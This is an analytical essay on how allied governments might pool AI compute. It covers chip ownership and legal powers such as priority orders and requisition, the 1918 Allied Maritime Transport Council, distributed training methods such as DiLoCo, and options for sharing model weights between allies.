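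Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their combined share of AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. After subtracting the Chinese share, less than a quarter remains for everybody else, including American companies such as CoreWeave and xAI, so allied firms must own considerably less than that. American companies often build data centres abroad, so they also own some of the 18% of compute located outside the United States and China, though Epoch does not say how much.

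The owner is often not the user either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch counts these chips as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
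| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Several parties can have a claim on a data centre even before anyone rents its chips. A technology company may share ownership with a property developer or outside investors, or pledge the data centre as security for a loan. A government that wants to use the chips may have to deal with the landlord, the lenders, the cloud company and the AI developer, each with contracts that protect its interests.

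Governments own little compute. In Epoch's older list of clusters, the private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes this rise to a shift in the clusters' use from scientific research to industry.

Private ownership weakens the American lead in compute, because a national total measures strength only if someone can direct how the chips are used. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, and considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. The objection is serious because, by Epoch's figures, China's total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, including smuggled chips, was only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. If Beijing could put every chip in the country to work on one project, while American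 companies kept theirs apart, the two sides' largest projects might be about the same size. That is an extreme case, because Chinese companies also need their chips to serve customers, and the chips are of several incompatible kinds.

### How a government can obtain compute

The most secure method is to buy the chips and install them in a public building. A modest cluster is affordable. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 a chip. At that price, the six G7 countries' 79,000 H100 equivalents would have cost less than $3 billion. Matching the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost about $60 billion, although newer chips offer more computing power for the money.

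Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that a data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. Germany was the slowest. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be more than six times larger after two years, so a cluster that would have held 1% of the world's compute when it was approved would hold about 0.16% when it opened two years later. They also calculated that a year's delay costs the owner of a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Private investors therefore prefer countries that can connect them to power quickly, and most of these are not in Europe.

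Supply is limited too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, found that chip production had become a binding constraint by May 2026 and that new factories take years to build. If CNAS (2026) is right, each chip Japan buys leaves one fewer for other buyers. A middle-power pool still gains from the purchase, because the chip might otherwise have gone to an American company. In a US-led pool, the purchase may only move the chip from one member to another.

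A government can avoid the wait for construction by signing a long contract for chips that are already running. It could also pay for the right to use a certain number of chips in a crisis. The United States has had this kind of arrangement with its airlines since the 1950s. The airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies, and in return the government gives them transport business in peacetime. But the owner of the chips may break the contract. Courts usually award compensation, which is of little use to a government that needs to finish a training run on time.

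Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can also require a company to accept an order and fill it before its other work, if the president judges this necessary for national defence. The government pays for what it orders, and the Act protects the company from having to compensate customers whose work is delayed. The Act covers services and facilities as well as goods, and its definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign countries. On paper, a president could use it to make an American cloud company put an allied training run first. It is less clear that a court would accept this for months of computing on another country's behalf. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically.

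Other governments have narrower versions of the US Defense Production Act. Canada has its own Defence Production Act, and a 2023 French law lets the state tell defence suppliers which contracts to fulfil first. The EU's Chips Act, also from 2023, allows the European Commission to give priority orders to subsidised chip factories during a declared shortage. This power does little for AI, because the factories that make the most advanced AI chips are in Taiwan.

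Allies have already begun to link these powers for military goods. The US Defense Department has security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. Each side agrees to help the other's urgent defence orders get priority from its own industry, though many companies in the allied countries take part voluntarily. Extending these arrangements to computing time would be much easier than writing a new treaty.

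Requisition goes furthest, since the government takes the property, or the use of it, and pays compensation afterwards. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally contained a power of requisition, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows ministers to make regulations to requisition property in an emergency. Those regulations expire after 30 days, so ministers might have to make new ones several times to cover a frontier training run, which can take months.

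### When the owner is foreign

All these powers work best on a company that has its headquarters, staff and data centres in the same country, but allied governments often have to deal with companies spread across more than one. Suppose Germany requisitioned an American cloud company's data centre near Frankfurt. The police could secure the building, chips and power supply in an afternoon, but engineers in the United States might hold the administrator accounts and encryption keys, and the company could lock the system from there. Even if German engineers got it running again, they would need software updates and spare parts, which the US government could forbid American firms to supply.

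A government can take control of a foreign-owned company's local office and still lose the use of what the company makes, as happened in the Netherlands in 2025. The Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker headquartered in Nijmegen. It had full legal power over the headquarters, but China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finished most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. In November the Dutch minister suspended the order.

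The owner's home government also has some power over a data centre abroad. The CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, requires American providers to hand over data in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data are stored outside the United States. American export rules still apply to advanced chips after they are sold. So an American-owned data centre in Frankfurt that depends on German law for its building permit and electricity may also be subject to American law for much of what happens inside it.

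For this reason, Abecassis and colleagues advise a middle-power partnership to minimize its use of compute located in non-member countries or owned by foreign companies. They accept that it might have to rent at first, but warn that renting creates substantial vulnerabilities over time. Their advice is sound for a pool that wants independence from Washington, but it rules out much of the compute counted in the national totals.

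### Ships in 1918

Allies have pooled private property on a huge scale before. In the First World War, Britain, France and Italy depended on merchant ships for food, coal and ammunition. German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping in April 1917, and there were no longer enough ships to carry everything the Allies wanted. Each government had its own list of urgent cargoes.

At the end of 1917 the three countries and the United States agreed to set up the Allied Maritime Transport Council, which first met in London in March 1918. Committees for wheat, coal and other goods listed what each country needed. Four officials, one from each country, compared the lists with the available ships and proposed cuts, and ministers then had to agree on the plan. One of the officials was Jean Monnet, later a founder of the European Communities.

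The Council could give orders to captains only through national governments, which had already taken control of their own fleets. Britain had by then requisitioned nearly all its ocean-going merchant ships, and the United States had requisitioned its larger ones. Private companies still owned and mostly ran the ships, but governments set the rates and chose the cargoes. When the ministers reached an agreement in London, each went back to his own government, which gave the orders.

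One of the Council's first problems was a shortage of coal in Italy. Shipping British coal to Italian ports would have tied up many ships on a long and dangerous route. Instead, France sent Italy coal from its southern mines, and Britain replaced that coal with shipments over the much shorter crossing to northern France. The Allies got more out of the same fleet because they could plan the whole fleet's use together. A coalition could plan its inference in the same way.

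In March 1918 the United States and Britain also took over more than a hundred Dutch merchant ships in their ports, under an old rule that lets a country at war use neutral property within its reach if it pays compensation. The Netherlands protested, but American and British crews took the ships to sea anyway, since any competent crew could sail a Dutch steamer. A government that took over a cloud company's data centre would find it much harder to run without the people who built it.

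The Council is an encouraging precedent for a US-led pool. It shows that allies can direct private assets together without merging their governments or buying out the owners. Britain, the leading power, accepted the arrangement even though it had the world's largest merchant fleet and could have kept more of its ships for itself. But the Allies created the Council three and a half years into a war they feared losing, and it did not last long after the armistice. Governments may be unwilling to control companies this way in peacetime.

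The precedent of pooled fleets offers less to middle powers. France and Italy had fleets, though they were too small, and the coalition included the country with the largest one. A compute pool without the United States would exclude the companies that own over 70% of the world's compute, so its members could direct only the small share held by their own firms and public institutions.

### Renting from a rival

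In 2026 one AI company rented compute to its competitors without any government's help. SpaceX had taken over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, along with its data centres, and then began renting out some of its capacity. Epoch AI names Anthropic and Google among the customers, and both sell models that compete with Grok.

A rental like this can give the best developer more compute without creating any. If SpaceX had handed over all the compute its AI division was using in December 2025, Anthropic's total would have risen from 1.19 million to about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, slightly above the estimate for OpenAI. The actual rental may be much smaller, but it still merges inputs before training begins.

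Those who trust the market can point out that compute already goes to whoever will pay most for it, and that a French company can rent chips in Virginia as easily as in Paris. No council has to compare lists of needs or persuade ministers to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown on rented chips, and OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold in two years. A new international body would struggle to match that speed.

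Markets are the better tool as long as chips are available and governments don't interfere. But they pool compute for any customer, including Chinese companies, which rent chips outside China. An alliance needs a pool that its rival cannot join and that still works when supplies run short. In a shortage, owners put their own plans first. Google rents compute to Anthropic while its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, needs chips for competing models. SpaceX can rent out its data centres this year and want them back next year.

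Governments can also override the market. In 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States used the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for its vaccine makers. The head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, publicly asked President Biden to allow the export of materials his company could not get from American suppliers. Within weeks, the United States redirected some of its own orders to India. Although India was a friendly country with ordinary commercial contracts, it had to wait for a political decision.

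The same could happen with chips. An American priority order would move a foreign customer down the queue, and the Act would protect the cloud company from a claim for damages. CNAS argues that scarcity gives the United States more leverage over chips and more reason to make sure each one goes to its most valuable use. CNAS has exports to rivals such as China in mind, but an ally might reasonably ask who will decide which uses are most valuable.

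For a US-led pool, rental contracts could supply most of what allies need in peacetime, provided that governments also agree in advance on who gets priority in an emergency. The security-of-supply arrangements are an obvious place for this promise. Allies would depend on Washington's willingness to keep it, since they could not control the chips themselves.

A middle-power pool cannot count rented American chips as its own, however good the contract. It has to begin with machines like Jupiter and Noetra, whose site and owner are both under a member's law. Its governments could add privately owned clusters through long contracts with domestic firms, and use priority orders or requisition as a last resort. This would give them firm control over a small amount of compute. They would still depend on Nvidia for the next generation of chips, and therefore on the American government's permission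 to export them.

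## Training one model in several countries

Jupiter and the data centre that Noetra plans in Japan are roughly 9,000 km apart. To combine their chips for a single training run, allies would need data centres this far apart to work on the same model at the same time. A few large companies already train one model across several of their own buildings. For states, the difficulty depends mainly on how much data the sites must exchange, how often, and over what cables.

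### How engineers split a training run

A model learns from text in batches. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, in batches of up to 63 million. At that batch size, the computers had to adjust the model's weights about 235,000 times.

The usual way to spread this work over several sites is data-parallel training, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. The sites go through the same steps for each batch:

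1. All sites begin with identical weights.
2. Each site takes a part of the batch that matches its share of the computing power.
3. It runs this text through the model and computes a gradient, a list with one number for every weight. The numbers show which way to change the weights, and how strongly, to make the model's errors smaller.
4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Each site applies the averaged change to its own copy, so all the copies are identical again.

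Apart from rounding errors, the result is the same as if one data centre had processed the whole batch. But no site can finish its update until the slowest one has sent its gradient.

Engineers can also divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations inside a single layer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, data parallelism needs one data exchange per update, while pipeline parallelism needs one at every boundary between groups of layers. Tensor parallelism needs one after every one or two matrix multiplications, and a large model performs hundreds of these multiplications per update.

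Companies therefore combine the methods and use data parallelism for the longest links. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has trained models since Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Meta kept tensor parallelism within small zones and ran data parallelism between buildings, so only 11.3% of the traffic left a building. Li and colleagues also found that putting the pipeline between buildings instead can be faster for models made of many specialised parts, called experts, because these models have more weights and therefore larger gradients.

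### Distance and bandwidth

The time for one exchange has two parts:

time = distance delay + (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ bandwidth

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so a signal needs about 33 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic through a 6,600 km cable. Transfer time also depends on bandwidth, the amount of data the link can carry per second. A gradient for a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, is 16 terabits. The MAREA cable between Virginia and Spain can carry 200 terabits per second (Tbps), so it could send the gradient in 0.08 seconds. A link of 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), which a data centre can get without laying new cables, would take about 53 minutes to send it.

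The difference becomes enormous when the sites have to repeat the exchange 235,000 times:

| Bandwidth | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Tbps (all of MAREA) | 0.08 seconds | 5 hours |
| 2 Tbps | 8 seconds | 22 days |
| 100 Gbps | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 14 months |
| 5 Gbps | 53 minutes | 24 years |

The table leaves out the distance delay, which would add only about two hours to the whole run for each crossing of the Atlantic. Its figures are also for two sites. When *n* sites pass data around a ring, each link carries 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times as much, which is 1.75 times for eight sites and never more than twice. Engineers can shorten the wait, though, by sending parts of the gradient while the chips are still computing the rest.

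NVIDIA tested this with a model of 340 billion weights. It divided 3,072 GPUs equally between Chicago and northern Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. A signal took 21 milliseconds to go there and back, about twice the minimum for that distance. The GPUs trained the model at over 96% of the speed they would have reached at a single site. If the allies with 105 units of compute lost no more speed than this, they would just meet the 95% they need to match a rival with 100.

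### A network of 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a proposed training run that would use 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than the largest American power plant can produce. The design spreads the run across 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A data centre next to each plant would connect to the others through 4,800 km of new fibre.

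The network would join about 3.7 million GPUs, with roughly the computing power of all the AI chips then in use, by Epoch's estimate. It would train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Epoch estimates that increasing the batch size beyond about 1.1 billion tokens would help little. With batches of that size, training would take about 1.8 million updates, so each update could take no more than 4.8 seconds to finish on schedule.

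Epoch wanted each exchange to take under 250 milliseconds, about 5% of that time. The gradient is 1,152 terabits. Links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps), or 6,000 Tbps, would carry it in 192 milliseconds, and the distance adds another 24, for a total of about 220. The run would therefore take at most five days longer than at a single site, even if the chips sat idle during every exchange.

The network is surprisingly cheap:

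| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre, including materials | $290 million |
| Optical switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Total for the network | $410 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Servers | over $150 billion |

Epoch concludes that training across distant sites is feasible but expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power there. A network of sites has more parts that can fail, and any new training method that needs more communication would work only on a single campus. Allies have less choice, because their chips are already in different countries.

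### Borders and oceans

A network of 4,800 km could also link sites across much of western Europe under the same physical constraints, but the politics would be harder. Epoch warns that permits for fibre between American states would be complex to arrange, and an allied network would need them from several national governments. Each site would also have its own electricity market, security rules and owner. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that when different institutions own the GPUs, firewalls separate them and their software is incompatible in ways that no single operator can fix. *ScaleAcross* (2026) points out that the training data, at least, can stay in its own country, because only gradients or weights have to cross the border.

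Ordinary data-parallel training also stops if any one site goes offline. If each of eight sites is available 98% of the time and they fail independently, all eight are available at once only 85% of the time. If one government ordered its data centre to save electricity during a cold spell, training would stop in the other seven countries too, at least until engineers had divided the work again.

Oceans limit bandwidth much more than they add delay. Epoch's links would carry 30 times as much as the MAREA cable. Sending the gradient of the 72-trillion-weight model through MAREA would take 5.8 seconds, longer than the 4.8 seconds of computing. If the chips stood idle during each exchange, the 100-day run would take about 220 days. MAREA could easily handle a model with a trillion weights, but only if the coalition had the whole cable. It also carries ordinary internet traffic, so allies would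 have to rent part of its capacity or pay for new cables.

This gives European members of a middle-power pool an advantage, since they can lay fibre between their data centres over land. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would have to join them through undersea cables. Routes from Europe to East Asia can exceed 15,000 km, so a signal would take at least 75 milliseconds each way. This delay is tolerable if an update takes several seconds. Finding enough bandwidth is harder, unless the sites can exchange less data.

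### Exchanging less often

Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges between sites. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Let θ stand for all the model's weights, *M* for the number of sites and *H* for the number of updates a site makes on its own between exchanges.

1. Every site starts the round with the same weights, θ.
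2. Site *m* trains on its own data for *H* updates without contacting the others, and ends with the weights θₘ.
3. It calculates how far its copy has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ *M*.
5. An outer update changes the shared model. In its simplest form, θ_new = θ − ηΔ, where η sets the size of the step.
6. Every site copies θ_new and begins the next round.

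Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, which average 0.06. If η is 1, the new weight is 0.44, the average of the three sites' values. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds. If those updates also lowered the weight, the outer update might lower it further, perhaps to 0.42.

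For the trillion-weight model on a 5 Gbps link, making 30 updates between exchanges would cut the communication time from 24 years to about 290 days. Making 300 updates would cut it to 29 days, and sending 4 bits per weight instead of 16 would reduce that to about a week. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) combines 4-bit exchanges with sending one piece of the model at a time while the chips keep computing, so much of that week's communication could happen without lengthening the training.

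*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) estimated in simulation the bandwidth needed to train a model with 405 billion weights. To keep the chips computing at least half the time, data-parallel training needed 126.5 Gbps, while DiLoCo with 100 updates between exchanges needed 2 Gbps.

The saving makes the result different from that of training at one site. Each copy drifts in its own direction between exchanges, and averaging the copies cancels some of what they have learned.

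### Decoupled DiLoCo

In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried only 2–5 Gbps, and training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google divided the work among eight groups of chips: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Training was about as fast as with all eight groups in one data centre. The team calls its comparison with conventional training "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The model was also small. A model with a trillion weights would exchange 83 times as much data, although its chips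 would also spend longer computing between exchanges.

Some of the best-known figures in the announcement come from simulations, and the accuracy figures come from Google's Gemma 4 models instead of the 12-billion-weight run:

| | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data-parallel | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on tests | 64.1% | 64.4% | Real training |
| Bandwidth needed for eight data centres | 0.84 Gbps | 198 Gbps | Simulated |
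| Useful computing time with frequent chip failures | 88% | 27% | Simulated |

A difference of 0.3 percentage points could be noise. The largest model in the team's accuracy comparisons had 9 billion weights. For the failure simulation, the team assumed 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. The 27% figure is for a system that stops completely after each failure. A fairer comparison is the 58% reached by data-parallel training that can continue with the remaining chips.

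"Decoupled" means that the groups can train at their own pace. A central program, the syncer, collects updates from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for late ones, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that breaks down can copy the current model from another group and rejoin. In an alliance, a power cut in one country would slow the training instead of stopping it. But the partners would have to agree on who runs the syncer, because its operator could leave out a member's contributions.

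Chips can also join a training run partway through. In one experiment, the team trained a model with 2 billion weights on four groups of chips and at times added as many as twelve more groups, to imitate computers that are free at night. The run took 38% less time with the same total amount of computing. Data-parallel training with the same extra chips cut the time by only 20%, because it lost time whenever the number of chips changed. So allies in different time zones could lend one another idle chips for training as well as for inference.

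Members of a coalition will also own different chips, because they bought them at different times. Google tested this with another 2-billion-weight model, using four groups of one type of its TPU chips and four of another. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, and the team added further random variation. These were the results with different rules for the syncer:

| Rule for the syncer | Useful computing time | Text tests | Image tests |
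|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for any one group | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, then briefly for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait gave nearly the same scores as a full wait, without leaving chips idle. This is encouraging for a pool that combines older and newer chips, since a site can make up for slow chips by using more of them. The evidence is weaker for chips from different manufacturers, because Google used only its own chips, all running the same software. Allied data centres may not share the same software.

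### What each extra site costs

Charles and colleagues measured how the penalty changes with the number of sites and the size of the model. They used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The table compares DiLoCo with data-parallel training on the same amount of text. Each copy of the model stands for one site:

| Weights in the model | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
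|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of sites and mostly shrinks as the model gets larger. With two sites, the larger models did slightly better than with ordinary training, probably because of the momentum in the outer update. DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication, also beat ordinary training.

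Small changes in loss can represent a lot of computing. By the study's formula for ordinary training, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%. A 0.3% increase in loss is therefore like losing around 6% of the compute, and a 1.1% increase is like losing a fifth. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a less favourable estimate from the same data: going from one site to eight is like dividing the compute by 1.5.

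The three allies have 105 units together. A 6% penalty would leave them about 99, and dividing by 1.5 would leave 70. The strongest ally has 40 alone, so merging is worthwhile in either case. It is much less certain that the coalition can match a rival with 100 units.

Newer studies have reduced the penalty for using many sites. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) changed the inner optimizer, the rule each site uses to turn gradients into changes in the weights. They trained a model with 512 million weights as up to 96 separate copies. With 96 copies, the loss rose by 12% under AdamW, the usual optimizer, but by only 2.1% under one called SPlus. With eight copies, it rose by 1.7% under AdamW and not at all under SPlus. These figures slightly overstate SPlus's advantage, because each is relative to the same optimizer at a single site, where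 SPlus did worse than some others. SPlus with 96 copies was 3.9% worse than the best single-site result.

They also found that most of the penalty remained even when the copies exchanged results after every update and had no time to drift apart. Much of the penalty therefore comes from the optimizer itself, which each site applies to a gradient from a small share of the batch. That gradient is noisier than one from the whole batch.

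Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) improved the averaging instead, in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* In a plain average, a few directions of change can dominate the others. Their method, IsoLoCo, evens them out before the outer update. It beat DiLoCo in tests with up to 128 copies of the model, and its lead grew with the number of copies. But the Decoupled DiLoCo team tried the technique behind IsoLoCo and found that its own averaging method worked better. The best method may depend on how often the sites exchange data.

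Researchers also disagree about how long sites can go without an exchange. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 updates and found that larger models tolerated long gaps better. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that gaps of 1,000 updates made little difference to a model with 160 million weights and noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. A gap of 100 updates seems much safer than one of 1,000.

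A coalition of states is at the favourable end of these studies, because it would probably join fewer than ten large sites. Model size is a bigger uncertainty, since the largest model in these comparisons had 10 billion weights, a small fraction of what a frontier model is likely to have. Some large developers also avoid any method that changes the result of training. Li and colleagues write that Meta considers only "lossless solutions" in practice, because others would complicate the work of the teams that tune and debug its models. A company with its own fibre loses little by avoiding such methods, but a coalition with ordinary links may have to use them and accept a slightly worse model.

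### Practice attempts travel well

The training described so far is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a math exercise, and a program scores them. Training then makes the better attempts more likely.

Generating the attempts at problems is a form of inference, and it can be split between sites almost as easily as answering users' questions. Each data centre needs only a copy of the model and a list of problems, and it sends back its attempts as text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, whereas a gradient for a trillion weights is 2 terabytes, 50 million times as large.

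The sites do need new weights from time to time, and a trillion-weight model would again take 53 minutes to arrive over a 5 Gbps link, but the sites can keep working during the transfer. According to Epoch AI, developers often let the sites use weights that are two to five updates old without disrupting the training. For INTELLECT-2, the largest project of this kind when Epoch wrote, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers to make attempts for a 32-billion-weight model. It discarded groups of attempts that all received the same score, because the model could not learn from them. This increased the scattered computers' share of the work, and they did four times as much computing as the computers that updated the weights.

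Allies could therefore pretrain a model at the largest site and use everyone's chips for the practice attempts. This would suit a coalition whose members have very unequal data centres, such as a US-led pool, because allied chips could contribute even if they were too few to make a difference to pretraining. The approach is less useful when attempts are hard to score. It is also not always the most convenient option. Prime Intellect, for example, ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

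### How far it has gone

The largest models that groups had pretrained over the internet by the end of 2025 were small. Epoch AI lists Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion weights, Pluralis Research's Protocol Model with 8 billion and Nous Research's Consilience with 40 billion. A model with 72 billion was still being trained. Training the finished models took about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time. For INTELLECT-1, contributors' computers alternated between working separately for about 38 minutes and exchanging results for 7 minutes, so communication took nearly a sixth of the time.

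Epoch considers training over the internet technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that projects using this method will gather enough compute this decade. The compute used in their training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, these projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch thinks they could run out of computers first. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days, but not a frontier model of 2025. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion worth of equipment, an amount that would have been enough for a frontier run in 2025, but Bitcoin pays people to join.

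This doubt applies less to governments, which can pay for large data centres and do not have to recruit thousands of volunteers. They are limited by how much compute they control. Training across borders lets a coalition use more of its chips for one model, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

Allies could start with low-communication training over the existing connections between their data centres and add fibre later. Douillard describes 2–5 Gbps as achievable with such connections. Agreeing on a common design and getting the software to work at every site could easily take longer than arranging the links.

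Every site in a data-parallel or DiLoCo run holds the full weights, so the risk of theft grows with each new member. A member that left halfway through could also keep the partly trained model. For middle powers, having a copy at every site is partly an advantage, because no partner could cut the others off from the shared model. An American company with a frontier model would have much more to lose from placing a copy in every allied data centre.

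Pipeline parallelism could avoid this, since each country would hold only some of the layers and none would have the whole model. Pluralis trained its Protocol Model by dividing the layers among computers and compressing the data sent between them up to 100-fold. But *PowerScale* (2026) describes pipelines over ordinary long-distance networks as highly inefficient and brittle. The layers also depend on one another, so a government that switched off its data centre would stop the run for everyone unless another site had a copy of its layers.

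## Sharing finished models between allies

Allies can also leave the training to one country and share the finished model. AI differs most from troops here, because a country that gives an ally a copy of its model still has the original, whereas a tank that Poland lends to Lithuania is no longer in Poland. Copying is also quick. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a 5 Gbps link could send in about 75 minutes. In Benson and Smith's model, this would mean an *r* close to one if the owner agrees to share.

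The ally still needs chips to run its copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding those weights would take at least 35 H100s, and serving a whole country would take far more. One ally can therefore train a model for all the others, but each can use it only as much as its inference compute allows.

### Three ways to share

The owner of a model, usually a company, can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet. It can install a copy in the ally's country but keep control of it. Or it can hand over the weights, either to the ally alone or to everyone by publishing them.

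| | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect it | Who can adapt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The owner, or the owner's government | The owner; the ally can only test its answers | The owner; the ally can add instructions and use any tuning service on offer |
| Weights on the ally's soil, under the owner's control | The owner, by withholding the keys; the ally, by cutting the power | The owner, and the ally as far as their contract allows | The owner, and the ally as far as their contract allows |
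| Weights handed over or published | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy |

Internet access is the easiest to arrange, and it lets the ally use the owner's chips as well as the model. But the ally has little say over what it gets. Leicht argues that customers usually cannot enforce the conditions of access under developers' standard terms, and that these young companies keep changing their prices and which models they offer. The owner can also see what its customers are doing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. A foreign ministry that used the model would leave a month's worth of its questions and documents with an American company.

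Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI. The supplier may raise its prices, as software companies do. It may hold back supply when computing power is scarce, much as OPEC does with oil. Or it may cut the country off, as Russia did with gas. Buying from several developers protects a country against high prices, and having its own data centres helps in a shortage. Neither helps much if the US government orders a cut-off, because the best closed models all come from American companies.

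Hosting the weights on allied soil gives the ally more security without giving it the model. Some AI chips can keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The owner's server checks that the chip is running approved software before it releases the key. The ally provides the building and the electricity. Its data can stay in the country, and the service no longer depends on a cable across the ocean. If the contract reserves the chips for the ally, the owner cannot easily give them to another customer. The owner can still stop the model by refusing to issue the next key.

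Leicht favours a version of this that he calls "compute for access". A government helps a foreign developer build data centres locally, and in return the developer guarantees the state a supply of AI and sets terms for local companies. He sees OpenAI's Stargate projects as early examples but considers most of them too small to supply a whole economy. In *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), he suggests that a coalition with enough compute could also offer to run American AI agents itself, which would give the developers a financial reason to grant access.

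An ally that receives the weights outright needs no key. Its researchers can study the model's inner workings, train it further on hospital records that must not leave the country, or remove its refusals to help with certain tasks. This is the riskiest choice for the owner. A licence can forbid the ally to pass the weights on, but it cannot prevent theft, and publishing the weights gives them to the rival as well as the ally. The owner can still withhold the next version from the ally.

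### The comparison with nuclear sharing

NATO has long kept powerful weapons on allied soil under American control. The United States stores B61 nuclear bombs, roughly 100 by most outside estimates, at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard them in peacetime. In a war, allied pilots could drop some of them from their own aircraft, but only if NATO's Nuclear Planning Group approved the mission and the American president authorised it. Electronic locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from setting off a bomb without the right code.

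An encryption key lets a model's owner station it abroad without relying entirely on guards, as locks did for American nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1960, visitors from the US Congress found American nuclear bombs hanging under allied aircraft at the end of a runway, with a single American soldier guarding them. Two years later, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

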